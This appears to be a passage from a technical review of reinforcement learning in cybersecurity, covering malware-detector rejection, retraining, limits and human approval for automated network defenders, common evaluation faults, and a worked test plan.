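Rejecting a file is better than giving a wrong verdict, but in both columns the opposite verdict is better still. A perfectly trained policy would therefore never reject a file under the published formula. DRMD's policies did reject files, presumably because they had learned that a verdict was doubtful but not to reverse it. If so, longer training could eliminate the rejections, and a designer who wants to keep them should value rejection between the two verdicts.

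### What DRMD's tests found

McFadden and colleagues tested DRMD on two collections of Android apps, Transcendent (259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018) and Hypercube (159,839 from 2021 to 2023). They trained detectors on the first year of each collection and tested them on each later month in order, so no detector learned from apps newer than those it was tested on. They represented the apps in two ways, with 10,000 Drebin features and with 379 Ramda features. The score is the average of the monthly F1 scores, out of 100. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and is usually right when it flags an app.

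The baselines were a linear classifier, a small neural network, and DRMD's network trained by supervised learning. None of the detectors in this table were retrained after the first year. The baseline scores are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| | Hypercube, Drebin | Hypercube, Ramda | Transcendent, Drebin | Transcendent, Ramda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 64.5 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 41.1 |
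| Best baseline, rejecting as many as DRMD | 64.5 | 11.1 | 52.7 | 32.0 |
| DRMD without rejection | 60.8 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 49.7 |
| DRMD with rejection | 67.4 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
| Apps DRMD rejected per month | 53 | 630 | 242 | 592 |

DRMD with rejection had the best score in all four columns. The largest gain the paper reports in these columns, 42.7 points on Hypercube with Ramda features, is misleading because rejection made the baseline much worse. The gain over the same baseline without rejection is 19.9 points. The baselines rejected the apps they were least certain about, which may have included much of the malware they would otherwise have caught.

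Reinforcement learning may also explain little of the advantage. A simplified DRMD, with a smaller network and equal rewards for every app, did worse than the best baseline in all four columns. Giving more weight to malware and recent apps put it ahead in all four. The supervised version of DRMD used a standard loss without these weights, and adding them might close much of the gap.

Evidence on the one-step formulation is also mixed. It beat the chained formulation in 74 of 100 settings, by 2.3 points on average, but did worse in three of the four settings without rejection or retraining. The two formulations also used different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chaining. Each setting had only one training run, and the paper's "±" figures describe the spread between settings, not between repeated runs.

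Each rejected app needs a manual review, and the 630 rejected each month are about 14% of Hypercube's monthly total. The paper cites older estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's store and that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand. At 10,000 apps a day, rejecting 14% would mean 1,400 reviews a day, and even the lowest rejection rate in the table would mean about 120. Harmless apps would also wait in the queue, which would delay their developers.

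### Retraining

The labels from these reviews can help the detector adapt to new files. In active learning, the detector selects which new files a person should label and then retrains on them. With 400 labels a month and no rejection, DRMD's score on Transcendent with Drebin features rose from 58.0 to 73.4. This gain was much larger than the gain from rejection, although the best baseline reached 81.6 with the same number of labels.

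Retraining a policy only on the apps it rejects is risky, because a policy that makes mistakes but rarely rejects anything gets few labels to correct them. On Hypercube with Drebin features, a policy retrained this way rejected just eight apps a month and scored 62.5, worse than without retraining. Adding more labels, for a total of 400 a month, raised the score to 79.0.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues studied how often to retrain supervised classifiers that distinguish families of Android malware. One of their triggers learns a boundary around most of the files in one batch of 50 and starts retraining when the share of files outside the boundary changes by more than a set amount in a later batch. The trigger needs no labels, though the retraining does. The classifier that did best under regular retraining, a small neural network, averaged 82% accuracy without retraining, 97% with retraining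 on every batch, and 95% with the trigger, which avoided about two-thirds of the retraining. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are an upper bound because they tuned the classifiers on the test files. They also chose the trigger's settings using results on those files.

Scheduled retraining keeps a policy from falling ever further behind, but the policy may still miss new attacks between updates. On a monthly schedule, the average delay between a change and the next retraining is two weeks. Retraining a network defender requires updating the simulator first, because training against the old attackers would teach the policy nothing new. The CAGE 2 monitor would also need new tables, which take 27 hours per attacker. More frequent retraining shortens the delay but leaves less time to test each policy and check that an intruder has not tampered with the data.

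### Forbidden and limited actions

Some protections work without detecting a change. A filter between the policy and the network can block certain actions outright, such as switching off a payroll server, or limit how often the policy may take them. A ban prevents a single disastrous mistake, but it also keeps the policy from switching off the payroll server if an intruder takes it over.

Limiting how many machines a policy can disable at once stops many small mistakes from adding up. On the cyber range, the policy trained without noise lost 11,770 points to its own shutdowns and isolations when it faced the guided attacker with users present. With a limit of three workstations at a time, it could have lost at most 3 × 5 × 240 = 3,600 points this way, which is still more than the 2,883 points lost by doing nothing. If false alerts have already filled the limit, a machine compromised in a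 real attack stays online.

Actions can also be set to expire. Isolating a workstation for two hours lost 600 points on the range, while isolating it for ten minutes would have lost 50. Expiry automatically undoes a mistaken isolation, but it also lets an intruder who is still on the machine back onto the network.

The policy should train with the same filter. If it could always isolate a fourth machine during training, it will face situations in deployment that it never had to handle. Its observation should also include how much of the allowance remains, because otherwise two situations that call for different actions will look the same.

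### A budget for disruption

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into the objective. The designer separates the disruption a policy causes from its reward, and sets a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected total disruption, such as hours of downtime. A common method works with the Lagrangian

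$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight for disruption, like those in an ordinary defence reward. The difference is that it rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while there is room to spare. The owner only has to say how much downtime is acceptable, which is easier than deciding how many points an hour of it is worth.

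The earlier example of a host that an attacker breaks into on 90% of clean steps shows what this changes. With a fixed penalty for restoring, the best-scoring defender restored the host every time if the penalty was below about 2.12 and never if it was above. Now remove the penalty and allow an average of 0.45 restores per step, half of what constant restoring would take. In the long run each restore undoes one break-in, so if the defender makes $x$ restores per step, the host is compromised on a share $1 - x/0.9$ of steps. The Lagrangian per step is

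$$-1.9 + 2.12\,x - \lambda\,(x - 0.45).$$

The best policy uses the whole budget and leaves the host compromised half the time. No fixed weight would reliably produce this policy. Its multiplier is 2.12, the same as the old threshold. During training, $\lambda$ may oscillate around that value while the policy switches between always restoring the host and never restoring it. The average over training could then meet the budget even though no single policy does, so a designer has to check the final policy.

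A budget of this kind stops a policy from causing endless outages for small security gains. It also accepts some missed attacks by design, and limiting only the average can allow very bad weeks. An average of one hour of downtime a week, for example, permits a single 52-hour outage each year. Limiting conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, would address that. The more serious weakness is that training enforces the budget only in the simulator. If the real network has three times as many false alerts, the policy may far exceed its budget, while a filter's hard limit would still hold.

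### Fixed rules and human approval

A system can hand control to a simple rule after an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) describes Rotman and colleagues' method, which switches from the learned policy to a safe heuristic when uncertainty about the observations, the policy or its estimate of future reward is too high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a "safety wrapper" that compares observed behaviour with learned behaviour at run time. Either method could stop a policy from acting on inputs its training never covered.

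The fallback has to be good in exactly the conditions that set off the alarm. On the cyber range, the hand-written rule did worse than inaction in every setting, so switching to it would have helped only when the learned policy was even worse. False alarms matter too. If the rule saves $g$ points after a genuine alarm and loses $h$ after a false one, switching pays only when the share of genuine alarms exceeds

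$$\frac{h}{g + h}.$$

At the 7% in the earlier example, the rule has to save about 13 times as much as it loses. While the fallback is in control, the system also loses the learned policy's skill, including against attacks that the policy would have stopped.

Human approval suits actions that do a lot of harm when they are mistaken. Suppose that on the cyber range a person takes ten minutes, or 20 steps, to approve each shutdown of a workstation. If the machine is compromised, the delay loses 7 points per step, or 140 in total. An unnecessary shutdown ten minutes into the episode loses 1,100 points. If the reviewer always decides correctly, approval is worthwhile when more than about 11% of requests are mistaken. This estimate leaves out other machines that the attacker might reach during the delay. Including them would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot if the attacker is fast.

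Approval also requires reviewers to have time to consider each request. If each step lasts 30 seconds, a policy that acts on 6% of steps would send about 170 requests a day. Reviewers might approve nearly all of them, so approval would still delay actions but provide little protection. Requiring approval only for a few drastic actions, and letting the policy monitor, scan and place decoys without it, would reduce both problems.

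These safeguards can interfere with one another. For example, a limit on shutdowns could block the fallback rule just as it takes over. A ten-minute wait for approval could produce transitions that were not in a monitor's training data, and so set off an alarm. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), most papers on monitoring propose a local safeguard without connecting it to the system's requirements, simulations and evidence from use.

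## How to evaluate a security policy

How tightly an owner should restrict a policy depends on how well it performs, which is often unclear from published results. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 studies of reinforcement learning in security for eleven faults. Every study had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

### Eleven common faults

The researchers searched three databases and found 1,603 papers after removing duplicates. They kept papers from highly ranked venues and papers from established publishers that averaged more than ten citations a year. Of the 363 that remained, 66 were in English, longer than four pages and mainly about applying deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) to a security task.

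Two reviewers judged each paper separately and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. They gave the same verdict 81.5% of the time, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.712, which implies that chance alone would have produced the same verdict about 36% of the time. They settled the other cases by discussion and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

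| Stage | Fault | Fully affected | Partly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Unclear description of the task | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| Modelling | Task modelled incorrectly | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| Modelling | Hidden information ignored | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Training | Missing hyperparameters | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Training | No analysis of variation between runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| Training | No evidence that learning had levelled off | 42.4% | 28.8% |
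| Evaluation | No case made for reinforcement learning | 12.1% | 31.8% |
| Evaluation | Source of the gains unclear | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Evaluation | Environment too simple | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Deployment | Assumptions that fail in practice | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Deployment | Change over time ignored | 34.9% | 19.7% |

The average of 5.8 includes partial cases. Adding up the columns gives about 3.0 full faults and 2.8 partial ones per study.

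Four of the five most common faults are gaps in what a paper reports. A policy may have finished learning even if the paper shows no learning curve, and omitting the hyperparameters does not make the policy worse, but these gaps prevent readers from judging how good it is. Training a policy only once is more serious, because the evidence from further runs was never collected.

The sample favours prominent papers. Less-cited work may well have more faults, though citations measure a paper's influence more than how carefully it was done. The researchers also withheld their verdicts on individual papers to keep the review constructive, so nobody else can check them. At least five of the 66 papers share an author with the review.

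These problems also occur outside reinforcement learning. McFadden and colleagues cite two other reviews of security research. An earlier one, on supervised learning, found at least three of ten faults in each of 30 papers. The other, on language models, found at least one of nine faults in each of 72 papers. The three reviews used different lists of faults, so their counts do not show which field's research is more careful.

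### Why one training run is weak evidence

Two training runs with identical settings start from different random weights and encounter different attacks, so they produce different policies. If the scores of $n$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the average score extends

$$\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

either side of the estimate. The factor $t$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only a few runs, and is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for 20.

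| Runs | Half-width of the interval | Chance that the worse of two methods scores higher | Chance of missing a failure that affects one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown | 24% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.24$s$ | 6% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.47$s$ | 0.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.28$s$ | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The third column assumes that the methods' true averages differ by $s$ and that scores follow a bell curve. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50. Five is a low minimum, since a training method that fails one time in ten would usually show no failures in five runs.

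In practice, the standard deviation between runs, $s$, can be very large. For the original version of Link, the web-testing program with the merged observations, the interval implies that $s$ was about 34 percentage points in the share of vulnerabilities found. With five runs instead of 20, the interval would have extended about 42 points either side of the average.

The same change in training can improve a policy in one run and harm it in another. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reports three runs of further training for KEEP, the CAGE 4 reference defender, against an attacker more damaging than the standard one. Each resulting policy was tested on three sets of 100 episodes. The average return rose by 70 points in one run and fell by 52 and 124 points in the others. A study with only one run could have concluded either that further training helps or that it does harm.

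### Variation between episodes

Testing one policy on more episodes does not make up for having trained only one. If $n$ policies each play $m$ episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Increasing $m$ reduces only the second term.

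In CAGE 4, the researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times with a partly corrected version of its training program, and the resulting policies scored about −190, −219 and −317. The standard deviation is about 66, although three runs give only a rough estimate. The released policy's score varied by about 63 points between episodes. Based on these figures, testing one policy on 100 episodes estimates the training method's score with a standard error of about 67 points, and testing it on 10,000 episodes still gives about 66. Testing five policies on 20 episodes each would reduce the standard error to about 30 with the same 100 episodes in total.

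The number of training runs and test episodes needed depends on the question. A researcher who claims that a training method works needs several runs. A network owner deciding whether to install a finished policy needs many episodes of that policy, because the policies from other runs won't be used on the network.

Some of the variation between episodes comes from the policy. A policy trained with PPO usually draws each action at random from its probabilities, and the audit attributes about 89% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores to these draws and their consequences. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for the policy, so the same command can return different scores. KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy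 as KEEP's, the gap is too small to show which entry is better.

Other details of the test matter even more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling from its action probabilities, its average return fell from −187 to −552. KEEP's evaluation script also has a parallel mode in which 12 workers replay at most 12 distinct scenarios, even in a test of 100 episodes.

### Did learning help?

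A policy can score well because its designer gave it good actions to choose from. McFadden and colleagues tested this with AutoRobust, the malware-disguising program, by comparing trained policies with one that picked edits at random. They used 20 runs for each and 20 test episodes per run. The random policy performed strongly. Trained policies could do better, but much of their success came from the available edits. Access to the detector's internal state did not reliably help.

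The value of learning is the difference in success rate between the trained policy and a random policy with the same actions. A paper that reports only the trained policy's success rate also credits the algorithm with any success that comes from the designer's choice of actions.

Random actions are a weak baseline for network defence because they restore and isolate machines for no reason. Doing nothing is often harder to beat, as it was on the 37-machine network. In CAGE 4, however, doing nothing is very easy to beat, with a return of about −6,593 against KEEP's −187, so beating it there is little evidence that a policy is good.

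Comparing a learned policy with a hand-written rule tests whether the task needed learning. In *The MAL Simulator*, the rule had lower costs than the learned defenders when every alert was correct, but one learned defender did better than the rule when alerts were noisy. Testing under only one of these conditions would have missed that the best choice depended on alert quality. Researchers should therefore test baselines such as this rule under every condition they use for the policy.

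A rule that can see the true state of the network shows how much room for improvement is left, although it is not a fair competitor. The audit tested such a rule against a modified CAGE 4 attacker that gains full control faster and then concentrates on disrupting services. Based on calculations from the published figures, the rule lost about 275 points per episode, while KEEP lost 1,116. Some of the gap comes from information KEEP lacked and some from poor decisions, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

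### Search

A search method simulates many possible futures at each step and takes the action that leads to the best ones. It is a demanding baseline because it can use the same simulator that trained the policy. If search does as well as the policy, the policy's main advantage is faster responses.

Hammar and colleagues built such a defender for CAGE 2. It keeps a set of guesses about the hidden state of the network and searches a tree of possible actions and observations from those guesses. It also uses the causal links between parts of the network to rule out combinations of actions that could not be optimal. With less than 15 seconds of search, it matched the best PPO method, which needs hours of training. The researchers prove that the search approaches the optimal strategy with more time.

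That guarantee applies to their model of CAGE 2, which they derived from the simulator's source code. A real network has no such source code, and even a precise search can choose the wrong action if its model is wrong. A PPO policy trained in a faulty simulator has the same weakness, so search is still a fair baseline for PPO.

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines search with learning by using a learned representation of the network to guide a tree search in CAGE 4. It reports better rewards and robustness than leading reinforcement-learning defenders, but such comparisons need care. According to the audit, a tree-search study and a study of a hierarchical defender each compared their own CAGE 4 score with a published one and credited the difference to their method. None of the five published comparison tables that the audit examined includes all the information needed to compare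 its numbers, such as the version of each defender, the attacker, and whether the policy drew its actions at random.

### Language-model defenders

A general-purpose language model can defend a network without training on the task. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with trained policies in CAGE 4. One team of five defenders used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other used KEEP with messaging added. The language-model team scored an average of −2,547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for the KEEP team. Against an attacker that focused on disruption, the language models did worse than no defence.

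The gap is large, but the comparison favours KEEP. KEEP was trained to maximise the CAGE 4 reward, while the language models' instructions deliberately left out the reward and any mention of a simulation. The instructions also gave the models no option to wait, although CAGE 4 ignores new orders to a defender that is still busy. In one episode with the stronger model, o3-mini, about a fifth of the reasons it gave for its actions fell into a group in which it ordered an analysis while a decoy was still being set up. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per setting, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. The result is good evidence that the small model does worse than KEEP with those instructions, but it is weak evidence about today's language models.

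The language-model team would be fast enough for a 30-second cycle, although it took about 104 times as long as KEEP, or 4,705 seconds per experiment. Even if each experiment covered only one episode of 500 steps, that comes to about 9 seconds per step.

Language models can also help train a policy without being needed when it runs. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), PPO trains on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 with a small bonus based on a language model's advice. The program consults the model only once every ten batches of 2,048 steps, so the advice takes little compute, and the finished policy runs at normal speed. The policy should outperform PPO trained with the same bonus for following a simple hand-written rule. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the bonus itself rather than the language model's advice.

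### What a test says about new conditions

A high score on the training problem shows only that the algorithm learned something. If the training networks come from a distribution $p$, testing on fresh networks from $p$ shows whether the policy learned more than those particular examples, and testing on networks from a different distribution $q$ shows whether it can cope with a change absent from training. The policy needs the same tests with new attackers and alerts. For example, good scores on CAGE 4's changing networks don't show how a policy handles new attackers if it always faces the same scripted one.

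A policy can be trained on fewer distinct examples than it appears. KEEP's training program runs 25 copies of the simulator, but they all share one seed, so they start with the same network. In a single comparison in the audit, training on one layout gave better scores at first but ended 70 points behind training on fresh layouts. It is plausible that fresh layouts lead to better final scores, but one would expect two ordinary training runs to differ by about 70 points.

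A policy's results against unfamiliar attackers depend heavily on who chooses the attackers. Castro and colleagues found that changing the attacker made little difference to the KEEP team. But the disruptive attacker in the audit increased KEEP's losses from 187 to 1,116, even though it uses the same actions as the standard attacker, with different probabilities and a different way of choosing targets.

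It is tempting to call that whole increase a failure to generalise, but a more destructive attacker would also do more damage to a policy that had trained against it. Let $J_q(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the new conditions, and let $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ be policies trained in the old and new conditions. The loss due to unfamiliarity is

$$J_q(\pi_q) - J_q(\pi_p),$$

and not the drop from $J_p(\pi_p)$ to $J_q(\pi_p)$. When the researchers trained KEEP further against the disruptive attacker, its return improved by an average of 72, 109 and 26 points in three runs. That is only a small part of the 928-point drop. Either most of the drop reflects a more damaging attacker, or the further training was too weak to find a good response. The rule with full information shows that a much better score was possible, at least for a defender that could see everything.

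### A worked test plan

Suppose an owner wants a policy to defend an office network with 40 machines, including a payroll server. The policy acts every 30 seconds and can inspect, restore or isolate a machine. An episode lasts two hours, or 240 steps. Hicks and colleagues advise stating the constraints and the criteria for success before building anything, so the owner sets the limits below before seeing any results. The numbers are illustrative.

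| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Training | 20 runs of 2.5 million steps |
| Attackers | Two scripted attackers from training and one held back |
| Networks | The training networks, new ones from the same generator, and ones with an extra subnet |
| Turn order | Attacker first, defender first, random |
| Alerts | Perfect, the error rate measured on the real network, three times that rate |
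| Baselines | Doing nothing, random actions, a hand-written rule, search |

There are $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 81$ combinations of attacker, network, turn order and alerts. If each of the 20 policies plays 20 episodes of every combination, the evaluation takes 32,400 episodes, or about 7.8 million steps, which is modest compared with the 50 million steps of training. The baselines play the same episodes with the same observations and actions, although the search baseline also needs the simulator as its model.

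With so many combinations, about four would show a significant difference by chance even if the policy were no better than the rule. The owner should therefore name the decisive combinations in advance. Here, those are the held-back attacker and the new networks, with a random turn order and the real alert-error rate.

The owner then picks one policy using a separate set of episodes and tests it again on fresh ones, because the highest of 20 scores is probably partly luck. Next, the owner keeps that policy fixed and trains several new attackers against it, in case one trains poorly. The owner also runs the policy in episodes with no attacker.

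For every test, the report should give the number of compromised machines after each move, the average over the worst 5% of episodes, how long an attacker controlled the payroll server, the hours of work that staff lost and, last, the return. It should also list which machines the policy acted on and which orders the simulator carried out, since the simulator may not carry out all of them. In the audit, when a supervising rule sent orders to KEEP's defenders without checking whether they were busy, only 60.5% of the orders took effect.

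Any of these results would rule out deployment:

- In the decisive tests, the 95% interval for the policy's advantage over doing nothing or over the hand-written rule includes zero, once quiet periods count in realistic proportion.
- More than two of the 20 training runs produce a policy that is worse than the rule. The owner will have to retrain when conditions change, and could not rely on getting another good policy.
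- A newly trained attacker gains control of the payroll server in more than 5% of episodes.
- Staff lose more than an hour of work a week in quiet periods.
- The policy isolates the payroll server even once when no attacker is present.

The last limit needs the most episodes. If an event never happens in $n$ independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about $3/n$. If a policy never isolates the server in 3,000 two-hour episodes, it could still do so as often as once in every 1,000 episodes, or about once every 12 weeks. Ruling out more than one such mistake a year takes about 13,140 episodes. A simulator can run the 3.2 million steps this requires, but a single emulated network would need three years. A filter that forbids the action is therefore better protection than any test.

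The owner still needs the emulated network to check the simulator. On the 37-machine network, about eight episodes per setting were too few to confirm the noise-trained policy's 2,278-point lead over doing nothing. If both defenders' returns varied as much as that policy's did, detecting such a lead with 80% probability would take about 68 episodes, or almost six days of continuous running, for each defender. The owner can run that many episodes for the chosen policy, the rule and doing nothing in one or two decisive settings. If doing nothing outscores the policy on the emulated network after scoring far below it in the simulator, the owner should reject the policy and correct the simulator before training another.
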